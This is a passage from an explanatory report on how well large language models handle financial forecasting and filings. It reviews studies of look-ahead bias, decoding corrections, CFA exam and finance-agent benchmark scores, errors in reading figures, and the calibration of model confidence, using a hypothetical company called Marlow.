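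A small model may be enough for simple tasks. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) used date-limited models to predict next-day returns from news. They obtained a Sharpe ratio comparable to that of leading models and concluded that look-ahead bias was modest in this application. Portfolios built with Kelly and colleagues' models also did almost as well as those built with models trained on all dates. But in both studies the LLM turned text into numbers for a separate forecasting model, so neither shows how much memory helps an LLM that makes the forecast itself.

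*Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) compared ordinary and point-in-time models as investors. The models managed a portfolio of Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia and Tesla shares in two six-month periods. Holding the five shares returned 25.3% in the first period and 24.8% in the second, so the market was about equally favourable in both. The ordinary models' training data probably covered the first period but mostly not the second. The point-in-time models were commercial models named Pitinf, with an effective cutoff of January 2020. Alpha here means the return above buying and holding, in percentage points, not adjusted for risk.

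| Investor | Alpha, April–September 2021 | Alpha, July–December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Pitinf-Small | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Pitinf-Medium | +2.4 | +3.3 | +0.9 |
| Pitinf-Large | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Rule: buy recent winners | +8.0 | +5.8 | −2.2 |
| Rule: buy recent losers | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
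| Random trading | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |

The ordinary models lost between 15 and 22 points of alpha, while the point-in-time models lost none. Memory is a natural explanation, but it may not account for the whole fall, because random trading and the rule of buying recent losers, neither of which relies on memory, each lost more than 10 points. The two periods were therefore less alike than their overall returns suggest. Benhenda argues that larger ordinary models suffer more because they remember more, but the larger Llama model lost less than the smaller one.

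The test covered five shares over two periods, so a few lucky trades could change the ranking. Benhenda calls for at least 20 to 30 shares and four or more periods. Even so, the 2021 results alone would have made DeepSeek look like an excellent investor, but in 2024 it did slightly worse than buying the five shares and holding them.

### Adjusting the model's output

Two methods leave the large model as it is and change the probabilities of its next token. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, use two small models. They train one on what the large model should forget, such as text from after 2010, and the other on what it should keep. Before each token they apply this formula to the models' raw scores, which become probabilities after rescaling:

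adjusted score = large model's score + α × (keep model's score − forget model's score)

Suppose Marlow's earnings fell in year four. The large model was trained on text reporting this and gives "fall" 90% and "rise" 10%. The forget model was also trained on it and gives 80% and 20%. The keep model was not and gives 50% each. With α at 1, the formula multiplies each of the large model's probabilities by the ratio of the keep model's to the forget model's. "Fall" becomes 0.9 × 0.5/0.8 = 0.56 and "rise" becomes 0.1 × 0.5/0.2 = 0.25. Rescaled to add up to 100%, they are 69% and 31%, so the adjustment has removed part of the memory. A second version of the method bans the tokens on which the small models differ most.

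Merchant and Levy tested both versions of the adjustment on 41 mergers that Google's Gemma 3 27B remembered, such as Microsoft's purchase of Activision Blizzard. They told the model that it was the end of the year before the merger and asked which companies the buyer might acquire. With the adjustment, the model named the real target significantly less often. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 77.9% to 77.6% with the formula and to 75.1% with the ban.

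In another experiment they asked Gemma to pick two shares to buy in each of several industries. Its airline picks reflected the reputations that Southwest and United had in the mid-2010s, and the adjustment reduced this bias. However, the small models must write answers in the same format as the large one, or the differences between them become noise. Erasing a model's memory of 41 known mergers is also much easier than erasing its memory of everything that happened after a certain date. *Divergence Decoding* (2026), a later paper on the method, treats a model retrained without the unwanted text as the ideal that the adjustment approximates.

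FinCAD, the method that Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, propose, needs no additional models. It runs the same model on two prompts. One contains the financial data for a trading decision, and the other contains only the company, the date and an instruction designed to bring out memories. FinCAD then strengthens the scores from the first prompt and subtracts those from the second:

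adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory

α varies by company and date. It rises when the model is unusually confident about how that company's shares moved after that date, and it should drop to zero after the training cutoff. A model that always gives optimistic forecasts for Nvidia gets little correction, because that optimism doesn't come from remembering one outcome.

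Li and colleagues tested FinCAD by letting models trade five famous shares from 2010 to 2020. FinCAD lowered the final value of Qwen2.5-14B's portfolios by 45% on average. Trading Nvidia with an initial $100,000, the model ended with $237,000 instead of $1,089,000. In 2025, after the model's training cutoff, FinCAD changed its results by less than 2% on average.

These lower returns do not clearly show that FinCAD removed hindsight. Holding Nvidia shares throughout would have turned $100,000 into $1,379,000, so anything that made the model hold fewer of them would have reduced its profit. Even without the correction, Qwen did worse than buying and holding on all five shares, which would be surprising if it had useful knowledge of the future. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of a change came from memory.

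Their comparison of eleven models is more convincing. They ranked the models by the Sharpe ratio each earned trading an S&P 500 fund in 2010–2020 and again in 2025. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.78 without correction and 0.85 with FinCAD. It fell to 0.55 when they anonymised the inputs and to 0.48 when they instructed the models more strongly not to use later information. FinCAD made the historical test a slightly better guide to later performance, while the two simpler remedies made it a worse one.

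FinCAD roughly doubles the computation for each token and can damage the model's other abilities. DeepSeek-7B's accuracy on school-level maths problems fell by 21 points, although four of the five models Li and colleagues checked lost less than two points on average across five general tests. FinCAD also needs the model's token scores, which some commercial services do not provide, and Li and colleagues tested it only on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

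## Errors in reading filings and doing the arithmetic

A model that isn't relying on memory can still make a bad forecast if it misreads a figure or miscalculates a ratio. In the Chicago study, removing the ratios from GPT-4's written analysis reduced its predictive power more than removing any other part, so wrong ratios would probably have made the forecasts worse. GPT-4 also had an easier task than a working analyst, who first has to find the figures in a long report, because it received them in a standard layout.

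### GPT-4 on the analysts' exams

The Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) programme is a three-level professional qualification in investment. Level I has 180 separate multiple-choice questions. Level II has 88, in groups that share a case description and often tables, and Level III adds written answers. In *Can GPT models be Financial Analysts?*, Callanan, Mbakwe and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 questions from seven mock exams for the first two levels, because the CFA Institute does not publish past papers.

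GPT-4 answered 73% to 75% of the CFA Level I questions and 57% to 61% of the Level II questions correctly, depending on the prompt. GPT-3.5 scored 58% to 63% on Level I and 46% to 48% on Level II. Each question had three options, so guessing would score about 33%. The CFA Institute does not publish its pass marks, so Callanan and colleagues estimated them from candidates' Reddit posts at 70% for Level I and 60% for Level II, with a lower minimum in each topic. They concluded that GPT-4 would have had a decent chance of passing both levels if the prompt contained solved examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning, and that GPT-3.5 would probably have failed both.

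Financial reporting, the topic closest to reading a company's filings, was one of GPT-4's weaker topics. At Level I, GPT-4 scored about 70% on financial reporting and over 90% on derivatives. At Level II, it answered 54% of the financial reporting questions correctly with a plain prompt. Those questions had nearly three tables each on average.

Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4's forecasting accuracy by eight points in the Chicago study, but it added less than one point at CFA Level I and four at Level II. Callanan and colleagues examined the Level I questions that GPT-4 answered correctly without writing out its steps but wrongly with them. In half of these it lacked the necessary knowledge, and in 29% it made a calculation error. In the rest it either imagined a requirement that the question did not contain or reasoned correctly and then picked a different answer. These percentages are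 consistent with a sample of 28 questions, so they are only a rough guide. GPT-4 almost never used a wrong formula, and its most common mistake on questions that needed a calculation was in the calculation itself.

### GPT-4 on real filings

FinanceBench, a 2023 benchmark, has more than 10,000 questions about the filings of US public companies. According to *Bad Genius* (2026), its 150 public questions are of three types, with 50 of each. Some ask for a figure or a ratio, such as Marlow's operating margin in year three. Others are generic analysts' questions that apply to many companies, such as whether Marlow needs a lot of capital to run its business. Annotators wrote the rest for a particular company and filing, and one about Marlow might ask why its stock of unsold pumps grew.

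Much of the benchmark tests whether a model can find information rather than calculate. *Enhancing Q&A with Domain-Specific Fine-Tuning and Iterative Reasoning* (2024) sorted the 141 public questions whose source documents were still usable. Of these, 53 ask for a single data point and 18 ask for a comparison of a few data points. Another 47 require a complex ratio with several inputs, and nine also ask whether the result is healthy.

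*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 Turbo gave a wrong answer or refused to answer on 81% of questions about filings. The model used retrieval, meaning that software searched the filings and passed it the passages that looked relevant. The failure rate therefore reflects the search software as well as the model, which cannot use a table that the search missed. The rate also combines refusals with wrong answers, although a refusal only wastes an analyst's time and a wrong answer can mislead.

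A model can pass a CFA exam and still fail on filings because the exam removes most of the difficulty of working with a filing. Callanan and colleagues' prompts averaged 116 tokens at Level I and about 1,060 at Level II, and they contained the figures needed to answer the question. The FinanceBench filings average 143 pages and about 117,000 tokens, according to *AgenticRAG* (2026). An exam also lists the right answer among three options, so a candidate whose result matches none of them knows that something went wrong. Candidates can also pass Level I with three in ten answers wrong, an error rate that would be unacceptable in a table of company figures.

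Bradford Levy's *Caution Ahead* concluded from a series of experiments that LLMs show "extremely poor numerical reasoning". Callanan and colleagues found GPT-4 more capable, since it usually knew the formula and often got the arithmetic right. Levy's conclusion fairly describes models that had to calculate without tools or long reasoning.

### Five kinds of error

Suppose an analyst asks a model for Marlow's operating margin in year three and the reason it changed. The correct margin is $50m divided by $560m, or 8.9%, down from 10.9% the year before. The model can get this wrong in several ways.

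| Error | What the model does | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | Divides $50m by $560m | 8.9% |
| Wrong retrieval | Takes net income ($35m) from a lower line | 6.3% |
| Wrong period | Takes year-two operating income ($60m) from the next column | 10.7% |
| Wrong formula | Divides operating income by operating costs ($510m) | 9.8% |
| Wrong arithmetic | Uses the right figures and formula but divides badly | 9.3%, say |
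| Invented fact | Gives the right margin, then blames copper prices, which the report never mentions | 8.9% |

Using the wrong unit is similar to using the wrong period, because in both cases the model finds the right item but misreads its label. Unit errors cancel out in a margin if both figures come from the same table, but they distort the result when the figures come from different places. Suppose Marlow reports its main statements in thousands of dollars, but a note gives the cost of its $10m plant closure in millions, as "10". A model that reads this as $10,000 and adds it back to operating income gets $50.01m instead of $60m, and misses that the margin without the closure would have been 10.7%, almost the same as the year before.

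One early error can reverse the final judgement. If the model mistakenly puts $60m in the year-three column, Marlow's operating costs come to $500m, which is $10m more than in year two. Sales also rose by $10m, so the model concludes that profit held steady and the business is sound. Costs were actually $510m, so they rose by twice as much as sales and operating income fell by a sixth. Every step after the error is correct, so a reader who checks only the reasoning will find nothing wrong.

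The choice of formula can matter just as much with real companies. US health insurers generally have to spend at least 80% or 85% of premiums on medical care, depending on the type of plan, or pay a rebate. *Finance Agent v2* (2026), Vals AI's benchmark of analysts' tasks, includes a question about whether the insurer Centene owed a rebate in 2020 or 2025. Vals AI's sample answer divides the 2020 medical costs by premium revenue and gets 86.2%, above both minimums. A model that divided by premium and service revenue together would get 83.1%, below the 85% minimum, and could conclude that Centene owed a rebate.

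The Centene answer also notes that the rules apply to each plan separately, and that Centene recorded $238m of rebates due on some plans at the end of 2020. The answer gave "no" for the company as a whole and still passed every check. Vals AI designs its questions to have a single right answer, but this one has a second defensible reading.

### Units, periods and notes

Markelevich (2025) measured how often an LLM misreads a filing. The test covered 26 accounting items in 5,000 annual reports from 2014 to 2023, some from the main financial statements and some from the notes. The model received each report as plain text, as a web page, or in XBRL, a format that uses machine-readable tags to identify each number's item, period and unit.

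With plain text, the model got 17.0% of the main-statement figures wrong and 29.2% of the figures from the notes. The error rates were slightly lower with web pages, at 14.7% and 28.5%, and much lower with XBRL, at 9.5% and 7.4%. Figures in the notes are probably harder to find in ordinary documents because companies lay out their notes in many different ways. XBRL tags remove that difficulty, which would explain why the notes were no harder than the main statements in that format.

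About half of the errors were errors of scale, such as reading thousands as millions. These affected 8.2% of the answers from plain text, 5.8% from web pages and 0.1% from XBRL. Many other errors remained with XBRL, and these may come from confusing similar items, such as total net income and the part that belongs to the parent company's shareholders. Markelevich's summary does not name the model, and it appeared on the website of XBRL US, which promotes the format. The differences are large enough that the choice of model is unlikely to explain them entirely.

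The model also made more mistakes with larger companies and those with more segments. In the Chicago study, however, GPT-4 forecast earnings more accurately for large companies than for small ones. Large companies may therefore have earnings that are easier to forecast but filings that are harder to read, so accurate forecasts for them don't show that the figures in the analysis are right.

### Finding a figure and calculating with it

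*Bridging the Arithmetic Gap* (2026) scores models separately on finding figures and on calculating with them. Its researchers scanned 95 annual reports from 19 Chinese liquor companies and asked models for 14 common indicators. Some, such as net margin, need only two lines of the income statement. Others combine statements, such as return on equity, which divides net income from the income statement by shareholders' equity from the balance sheet.

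GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, found 92.6% of the figures it was asked for. When it reasoned step by step, it got 80.4% of calculations right if the figures came from one statement, but only 42.1% if they came from more than one. Misread figures explain only part of that drop. If a calculation needed four figures and the model found each one 92.6% of the time, it would have all four about 74% of the time. The rest of the loss must come from choosing the wrong items, combining them wrongly or miscalculating. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model from Alibaba, found 88.4% of the figures but got only 1.7% of the cross-statement calculations right.

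More recent models still have trouble choosing the right items. In *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models complete financial statements from Chinese companies, averaging 16,000 tokens, and asked for either one indicator or a table of several indicators over several periods. They asked each question with and without the formula.

| Model | One indicator, formula given | One indicator, no formula | Table, formula given | Table, no formula |
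|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.6% | 64.9% | 70.7% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.5% | 65.8% | 65.6% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.3% | 60.9% | 66.9% | 34.2% |

Tong and colleagues describe the fall in accuracy without formulas as a collapse, but the scoring exaggerates it. A table counts as correct only if every value in it is right, and tables average nearly eight values. Misunderstanding one formula makes a whole row wrong, so the whole table is marked wrong. The drop of 13 to 16 points on single indicators is a better measure of how much the missing formula matters.

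Many of the errors involved reporting periods. Chinese companies' interim reports give totals for the year to date, so a model has to calculate figures for the last twelve months. Suppose Marlow reported revenue of $300m for the first half of year four, $270m for the first half of year three and $560m for all of year three. Its revenue for the last twelve months would be $300m + $560m − $270m, or $590m. A model that takes the nearest column instead will report $300m or $560m. Models also confused amounts at a point in time with amounts over a period. Other errors came from judging an item by its name. "Notes payable" sounds like borrowing, but in Chinese accounts it is usually an interest-free debt to suppliers, so a model that counts it as a loan overstates the company's borrowing.

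Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key. Tong and colleagues generated the answers with a program, and experts then checked and corrected those in the test set, which is the set shown in the table. On a sample of 13,299 questions from the training set, Gemini scored 34.5% on tables with the formula given, compared with 70.7% on the test set. The two sets have a similar mix of questions, so the most likely explanation is that many of the uncorrected answers are wrong. Other benchmarks whose answers nobody has checked by hand may have the same problem.

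Models trained specially for finance did worst. DianJin-R1-32B got 41.3% of single indicators right when given the formula, and Fin-R1 got 10.9%. This may be because they are much smaller than the leading general models. When Tong and colleagues gave an open Qwen model extra training on 6,301 worked solutions, its score without formulas rose by 8.5 points on single indicators and 3.8 on tables.

### The exams in 2025

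The CFA exams are no longer much of a test for the best models. In *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 980 mock questions from all three levels to GPT-4 and to newer models that reason at length before answering. These are the scores with a plain prompt.

| Model | Level I | Level II | Level III, multiple choice | Level III, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
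| GPT-4 (2023) | 73.3% | 55.7% | 59.8% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 94.6% | 89.8% | 75.0% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 96.1% | 94.3% | 73.5% | 71.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro (2025) | 97.6% | 93.2% | 81.8% | 86.6% |

GPT-4's score on Level I of the CFA exam almost exactly matches the one Callanan and colleagues found. The 2025 models passed all three levels, and GPT-5 made almost no errors on quantitative topics. Ethics had become the hardest subject, and the best models got 17% to 21% of the Level II ethics questions wrong. In summer 2025, *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* had already found that several leading models passed mock Level III exams, although their essay scores varied widely.

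Only 22% of the Level I questions in Patel and colleagues' newer mock exams need a calculation, compared with 42% in Callanan and colleagues' set. An LLM marked the written answers, and it may have favoured longer ones. Some of the questions could also have been in the newer models' training data. None of this is likely to explain the rise from 56% to over 90% at Level II, but it makes the scores a poor guide to how well a model will read Marlow's annual report.

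### Finance agents in 2026

By 2026 the harder benchmarks tested agents, models that can take many steps and use tools. *Finance Agent v2* grew out of the *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025), for which people with at least two or three years' experience at large investment banks wrote 537 questions. The questions mostly used documents from 2024 onwards, later than most models' training data. The second version has 927 questions, of which Vals AI keeps 450 private for its rankings. The agents can search the SEC's filings and the web, download and query documents, look up share prices and use a calculator.

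Three other LLMs grade each answer against a list of checks, and an answer that fails any "dealbreaker" check scores zero. On 29 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 65.4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58.9% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 53.5%. The ranking depends little on price. GLM 5.3 Flash scored 57.9% at $0.10 a question, while Claude Fable 5.1 cost $8.35 a question. Vals AI has since replaced this version of the benchmark.

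Scores varied widely between tasks. The best agent on each kind of task scored 84.8% on analysing earnings and 81.8% on extracting and calculating reported figures, but only 52.0% on comparing companies' valuations, which requires analysts to adjust each company's debt for items in the notes. The best score on financial modelling, such as estimating what a company is worth from its future cash flows, was 34.5%. On one financial modelling question, Claude Opus 4.7 took 12 turns and passed most of the checks. The much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano took 34 turns, mostly doing one calculation at a time, and its figures were close but not close enough to be marked correct.

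The best model passed every check on 50.9% of questions according to one part of Vals AI's report and 55.8% according to another. Even at the higher figure, an analyst could expect more than four in ten answers to contain a mistake or an omission.

Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues found a similar pattern in *FrontierFinance* (August 2026). They wrote 220 research questions and more than 11,500 yes-or-no criteria for grading the answers, and the score is the share of criteria met. Claude Fable 5 scored 49.2%, the highest of the models they ran with standard open-source tools. A system from their own company, Samaya AI, scored 56.0%, but that result deserves some scepticism because the company also wrote the test. Samaya's system scored 80% on the third of questions they rated easiest, such as how many people US Steel employs, and 37% on the hardest third.

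Questions have more than 50 criteria on average, and an answer can miss a criterion by leaving something out, so a score of 49% doesn't mean that half of what the model wrote was false. The weakest areas were searching for companies that fit a description and researching whole industries, where the best systems scored 33% and 39%. Zhang and colleagues consider plain data extraction largely solved, which fits the results of tests in which the data are already well organised. In Snorkel AI's benchmark, where agents answer questions about annual reports by querying a database and running code, GPT-5 and o3 both scored 81%. The tests on complete Chinese statements suggest that untidy reports are harder for models to read.

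A model can also check a company's statements for mistakes. *FinRule-Bench* (2026) gives models a statement and one or more accounting rules, such as that assets must equal liabilities plus shareholders' equity. In the easiest task, the model says whether the statement obeys one rule. In the others, it picks the broken rule from a list, or finds several violations and the rows where they occur. If Marlow's balance sheet had assets of $400m, liabilities of $250m and equity of $140m, the model should notice the missing $10m and any other errors. *FinRule-Bench* found that models systematically failed to find all the violations, and that overall accuracy scores hid this failure. This is a serious weakness in an auditor, because a reader can't easily tell that a list of errors is incomplete.

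### What tools fix and what they leave

A calculator prevents arithmetic errors but not other kinds. It will divide $60m by $560m as accurately as $50m by $560m, whichever is the right calculation. The best agents in *Finance Agent v2* use the calculator more than any other tool and still fail on most modelling questions, which suggests that their remaining errors come from entering the wrong numbers or misusing the result.

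Letting the model write code helps when a calculation has many steps. In *Bridging the Arithmetic Gap*, it raised GPT-oss-120B's accuracy on calculations across financial statements from 42.1% to 59.8%. On calculations within one statement, it raised the scores of the three Qwen models by 5 to 13 points but did not help GPT-oss-120B, which scored 78.0% with code and 80.4% without. Writing code also made some models worse at finding figures. Qwen3-32B found 92.6% of them when it reasoned in words and 68.4% when it wrote programs, perhaps because it had to copy the numbers into its code or because the programs failed to run.

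Retrieval reduces a 143-page report to a few passages, so the model is less likely to confuse one table with another. But if the search returns last year's report or a single division's results, the model will probably use them and give a wrong answer that looks well sourced. Tagged data specifies units and periods, but the model still has to choose between similar items. Supplying the formula helps with that choice, as the tests on Chinese statements showed, but someone has to know which formula is right. Centene's ratio, for example, depended on what its own filings count as premium revenue.

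Invented facts are the hardest errors to prevent with tools. A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by its source, such as the copper prices in the Marlow example. Retrieval makes hallucinations less likely by giving the model text to quote, but the model can still add its own explanation. For some questions, Tong and colleagues left out a report needed for the answer, so the correct response was to say that the question could not be answered. Zhang and colleagues found that when agents recalled web addresses from memory instead of searching for them, the addresses were wrong much more often. Invented sales figures are harder to notice than invented addresses because they don't produce an error message.

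### The cost of checking

The time needed to check an answer depends on the kind of error. Anyone can redo a division in seconds. Tracing a figure to its source takes a minute or two if the model gives the page number, but much longer if the analyst has to search 143 pages. Someone who knows the industry can quickly spot a wrong formula, but other readers will miss it. To confirm that a report never mentions copper prices, an analyst has to search the whole report, including for other terms with the same meaning.

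Even with a modest error rate, every figure needs checking. Markelevich's model got 14.7% of main-statement figures wrong when it read them from web pages. If the errors were independent, a note with ten such figures would contain at least one mistake about 80% of the time. At an error rate of 2%, which the best models may now achieve on simple figures, the chance would be 18%. Errors tend to cluster in complicated companies, so the chance is probably lower than these estimates for a typical company and higher for a complicated one.

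No published study appears to measure how long analysts spend checking models' answers, so this estimate is rough. Gemini 4 Argon took an average of 16 minutes and $4.38 to answer one of Vals AI's questions. If an answer about Marlow contains 30 figures and an analyst needs two minutes to trace each one, checking takes an hour. At $100 an hour, that costs more than 20 times as much as the answer. The model still saves money if the analyst would have needed three hours to do the work alone, but not if the analyst could have done it in one.

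Analysts can spend less time checking by tracing the figures that the conclusion depends on and sampling the rest. For Marlow, they would trace operating income in years two and three, because an error in either could make a weakening business look healthy. They should also read the notes on one-off items, since adding back the plant closure would change the conclusion again.

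## Overconfidence and calibration

Analysts could spend less time checking a model's answers if its confidence showed which ones were likely to be wrong. In the Chicago study, GPT-4's more confident forecasts were right somewhat more often. But confidence scores can rank forecasts usefully and still be much too high. If a model's stated confidence is 90% for its most confident forecasts and 80% for its least confident, but they are right 62% and 58% of the time, anyone who bets according to the stated figures will bet far too much.

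### What calibration means

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it makes 100 forecasts at 70% confidence, about 70 should be correct. A single forecast can't show whether a model is well calibrated, because a reasonable 70% forecast will be wrong about three times in ten.

"Overconfidence" can refer to several faults. A model can overstate its chance of being right, for example by giving 90% confidence to forecasts of direction that are right 60% of the time. It can also give ranges that are too narrow. If a model gives an 80% chance that a company will earn between $3.40 and $3.60 a share, but its ranges for similar companies contain the actual result only half the time, it is underestimating how much earnings vary. A model can also lean towards optimism, for example if its EPS forecasts for 100 companies average $3.90 and the results average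 $3.60.

A forecaster can have any of these faults without the others. For example, an optimist may give ranges wide enough to contain most results, and a forecaster with narrow ranges may be too high as often as too low.

### Measuring it

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the forecasts into groups by stated confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

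ECE = sum over groups of (share of forecasts in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

Suppose a model forecasts the direction of earnings for Marlow and nine other companies.

| Stated confidence | Forecasts | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 15 points | 6 points |
| 80% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 30 points | 12 points |
| 95% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 45 points | 9 points |

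The ECE is 27 points, or 0.27. The model's average confidence is 75% and its accuracy is 60%, so it is overconfident by only 15 points overall. ECE is higher because it averages the size of the gaps regardless of direction, whereas in the simple average the model's underconfidence in the 60% group cancels out part of its overconfidence in the others.

Ten forecasts are far too few to test calibration. The four forecasts in the top row can be 50% or 75% right but not 60%, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have a gap of at least 10 points there. With these groups, the ECE can't fall below 7 points. Small samples therefore make models look worse calibrated than they are.

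A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't make forecasts useful. Earnings rose in 55.5% of the Chicago sample, so a forecaster who said "rise, 55.5%" for every company would have had an ECE of zero and told investors nothing about which companies to prefer. Useful confidence scores also have to be higher for the forecasts that come true than for the others, a property called resolution. The Brier score reflects both calibration and resolution. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A 70% forecast of a rise scores 0.09 if earnings rise and 0.49 if they fall.

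### Stated and inner confidence

A model's stated confidence is the number it writes when asked how sure it is. Its inner confidence comes from the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. Kim and colleagues recorded both in the Chicago study.

*Out of the Black Box* (Chen, Didisheim and Somoza, 2026) calculates a model's "inner confidence" from the probabilities it gives to the possible answers. Suppose a prompt asks whether Marlow's earnings will rise (A) or fall (B), and the model gives B a probability of 0.70, A 0.25 and all other tokens 0.05. The paper leaves out the other tokens, which makes the probability of B 0.70/0.95, or 0.74. Inner confidence is the distance from 0.5, here 0.24, and ranges from 0 when the two answers are equally likely to 0.5 when the model is certain. If the prompt then asks for a confidence score, the model might write 0.85 or 0.60, because the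 two measures need not agree.

A model's stated confidence can also depend on the answer it has just given. When Chen, Didisheim and Somoza gave GPT-4o the same news article several times, it sometimes classified the article as positive and sometimes as negative. Its stated confidence was 0.034 higher on average when it had answered "positive".

Inner confidence is easiest to interpret when the model writes its answer first. If the model reasons first, as GPT-4 did in the Chicago study, the probability of its final word depends heavily on the argument it has just written. A model that has written three paragraphs about Marlow's shrinking margins will give "fall" a high probability, even if it could easily have written a different argument.

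### Confidence in earnings forecasts

In their press-release study, Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a confidence score from 0 to 1 with each EPS forecast, and the scores averaged 0.685, with a median of 0.7. Such scores are hard to test for calibration, because an EPS forecast is almost never exactly right and a score of 0.7 doesn't specify how close it should be. GPT-4 got the direction right only 47.7% of the time, so if the scores were meant as the chance of doing so, it was overconfident by about 21 points.

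Li and colleagues instead tested whether the scores varied with signs of good analysis. GPT-4 had picked the three sentences in each release that it considered most useful for forecasting. Its confidence was related to how readable and forward-looking those sentences were, to their tone, and to how many of its chosen financial metrics matched the ones analysts forecast, all of which were also related to accuracy. But its confidence also rose with the length of the sentences, which was unrelated to accuracy.

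GPT-4's confidence did not systematically fall after its knowledge cutoff, although its forecasts became less accurate. The average error rose by 1% of the share price, about an eighth of the average error in the whole sample. An investor who relied on its confidence scores would have had no warning that the model's knowledge was out of date.

### A reliability score from 0 to 7

Li and colleagues built a reliability score for GPT-4's forecasts. A forecast gets one point if the sentences GPT-4 picked are more readable than the average sentence in the release, one if they are more forward-looking, and one if they are more positive. It gets up to three points for metrics that match those analysts emphasise, and one point if GPT-4's stated confidence is above 0.7.

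Suppose GPT-4 picks sentences from Marlow's release that are clear and forward-looking but gloomier than the rest, which earns two points. It chooses revenue and two ratios, while analysts follow revenue, operating income and net income, so it gets one more point. Its stated confidence of 0.75 brings the total to four. This was the most common score in the study, and about 70% of forecasts scored three, four or five.

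The average error fell steadily from 13% of the share price at scores of 0 and 1 to 3% at a score of 7. Li and colleagues found the same pattern among large and small companies, and among those with many and few analysts. But even 3% is a large error for many companies. At Marlow's share price of $42, it would be $1.26, more than a third of the company's EPS. The median error in the whole sample was only 2.5%, so some very large errors raise these averages.

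The score is also hard to use when there are no analysts' forecasts, which is when investors most need it. Three of its seven points depend on knowing which metrics analysts emphasise, so without analysts a forecast can score at most four. An investor who has the analysts' forecasts could simply use those, which were more accurate on average. Li and colleagues also built the score from patterns in the same forecasts they tested it on, so it may work less well on new ones.

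### Extrapolation, optimism and narrow ranges

Forecasts of share returns are easier to test for optimism and for ranges that are too narrow. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o past returns without company names and asked it to predict the next ones.

In one study, GPT-4o was entered in 1,283 contests from Forcerank, a website where people had ranked ten stocks by how well they expected them to do over the following week. The model saw each stock's returns for the previous 12 weeks. It tended to rank recent winners highest, and gave the latest week more than ten times the weight of the week before, compared with about three times for the human players. Actual returns tended to reverse, so both the model's rankings and the players' were negatively related to the following week's returns. GPT-4o's average stated confidence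 in its rankings was 0.73, and taking its confidence scores into account did not improve accuracy.

Expecting recent trends to continue is called over-extrapolation. GPT-4o extrapolated just as strongly from returns after its training cutoff, so memory of past returns doesn't explain it. It also did so when Chen and colleagues described the same numbers as changes in companies' cash flow, so a model may extrapolate from accounts as well. If it did, the fall in Marlow's EPS from $4.20 to $3.50 would make it more likely to forecast another fall. In the Chicago study, though, predicting that last year's change would repeat was slightly less accurate than a coin toss.

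Chen and colleagues also generated artificial series of market returns. Some series tended to continue in the same direction, and others tended to reverse. GPT-4o gave the latest month nearly the same weight in both cases, so it was evidently applying a general rule rather than inferring from each series whether trends lasted.

One study tested GPT-4o's forecast ranges by giving it up to ten years of a stock's monthly returns and asking for next month's expected return, a low value that the return had a 10% chance of falling below, and a high value that it had a 10% chance of exceeding. The range between the low and high values should therefore contain 80% of outcomes. The study compared the answers with the average and the corresponding percentiles of the historical returns.

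| 485 forecasts of next month's return | GPT-4o | Historical returns |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 2.0% | 1.38% |
| Average width of the 80% range | 21.1 points | 24.8 points |
| Outcomes inside the range | 69.3% | 78.0% |

GPT-4o forecast a return of 2.0% a month, which compounds to about 27% a year. The actual return averaged 1.12% a month, or about 14% a year. The model forecast a loss in fewer than 1% of cases. Its forecasts were higher than the historical average by a statistically significant margin, but the sample is so small that their difference from actual returns could be due to chance.

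GPT-4o overestimated the average return but underestimated the chance of large gains. About 19% of outcomes were above its high value and 11% were below its low value, when each should have been 10%. Its ranges did not allow enough for the fact that a share can lose at most 100% of its value but can gain much more than that.

It is unclear how much too narrow the ranges are. Chen, Green and colleagues (2024), in the first version of the same study, used 10,000 forecasts and found that 76.9% of outcomes fell inside the range, compared with 79.0% for historical returns. They later cut the sample so that they could test more prompts. The smaller sample covers only 50 months, and share prices tend to move together, so a few unusual months could have had a large effect.

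Even the lower figure compares well with the record of company executives. In a 2013 study by Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, actual stock market returns fell inside chief financial officers' 80% ranges only 36% of the time. However, the executives were forecasting the whole market, while GPT-4o was forecasting single stocks and was given ten years of data. People also do better when they see past returns. GPT-4o had one clear advantage over people, in that its ranges widened appropriately when the prompt asked for more certainty.

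### How little better prompts helped

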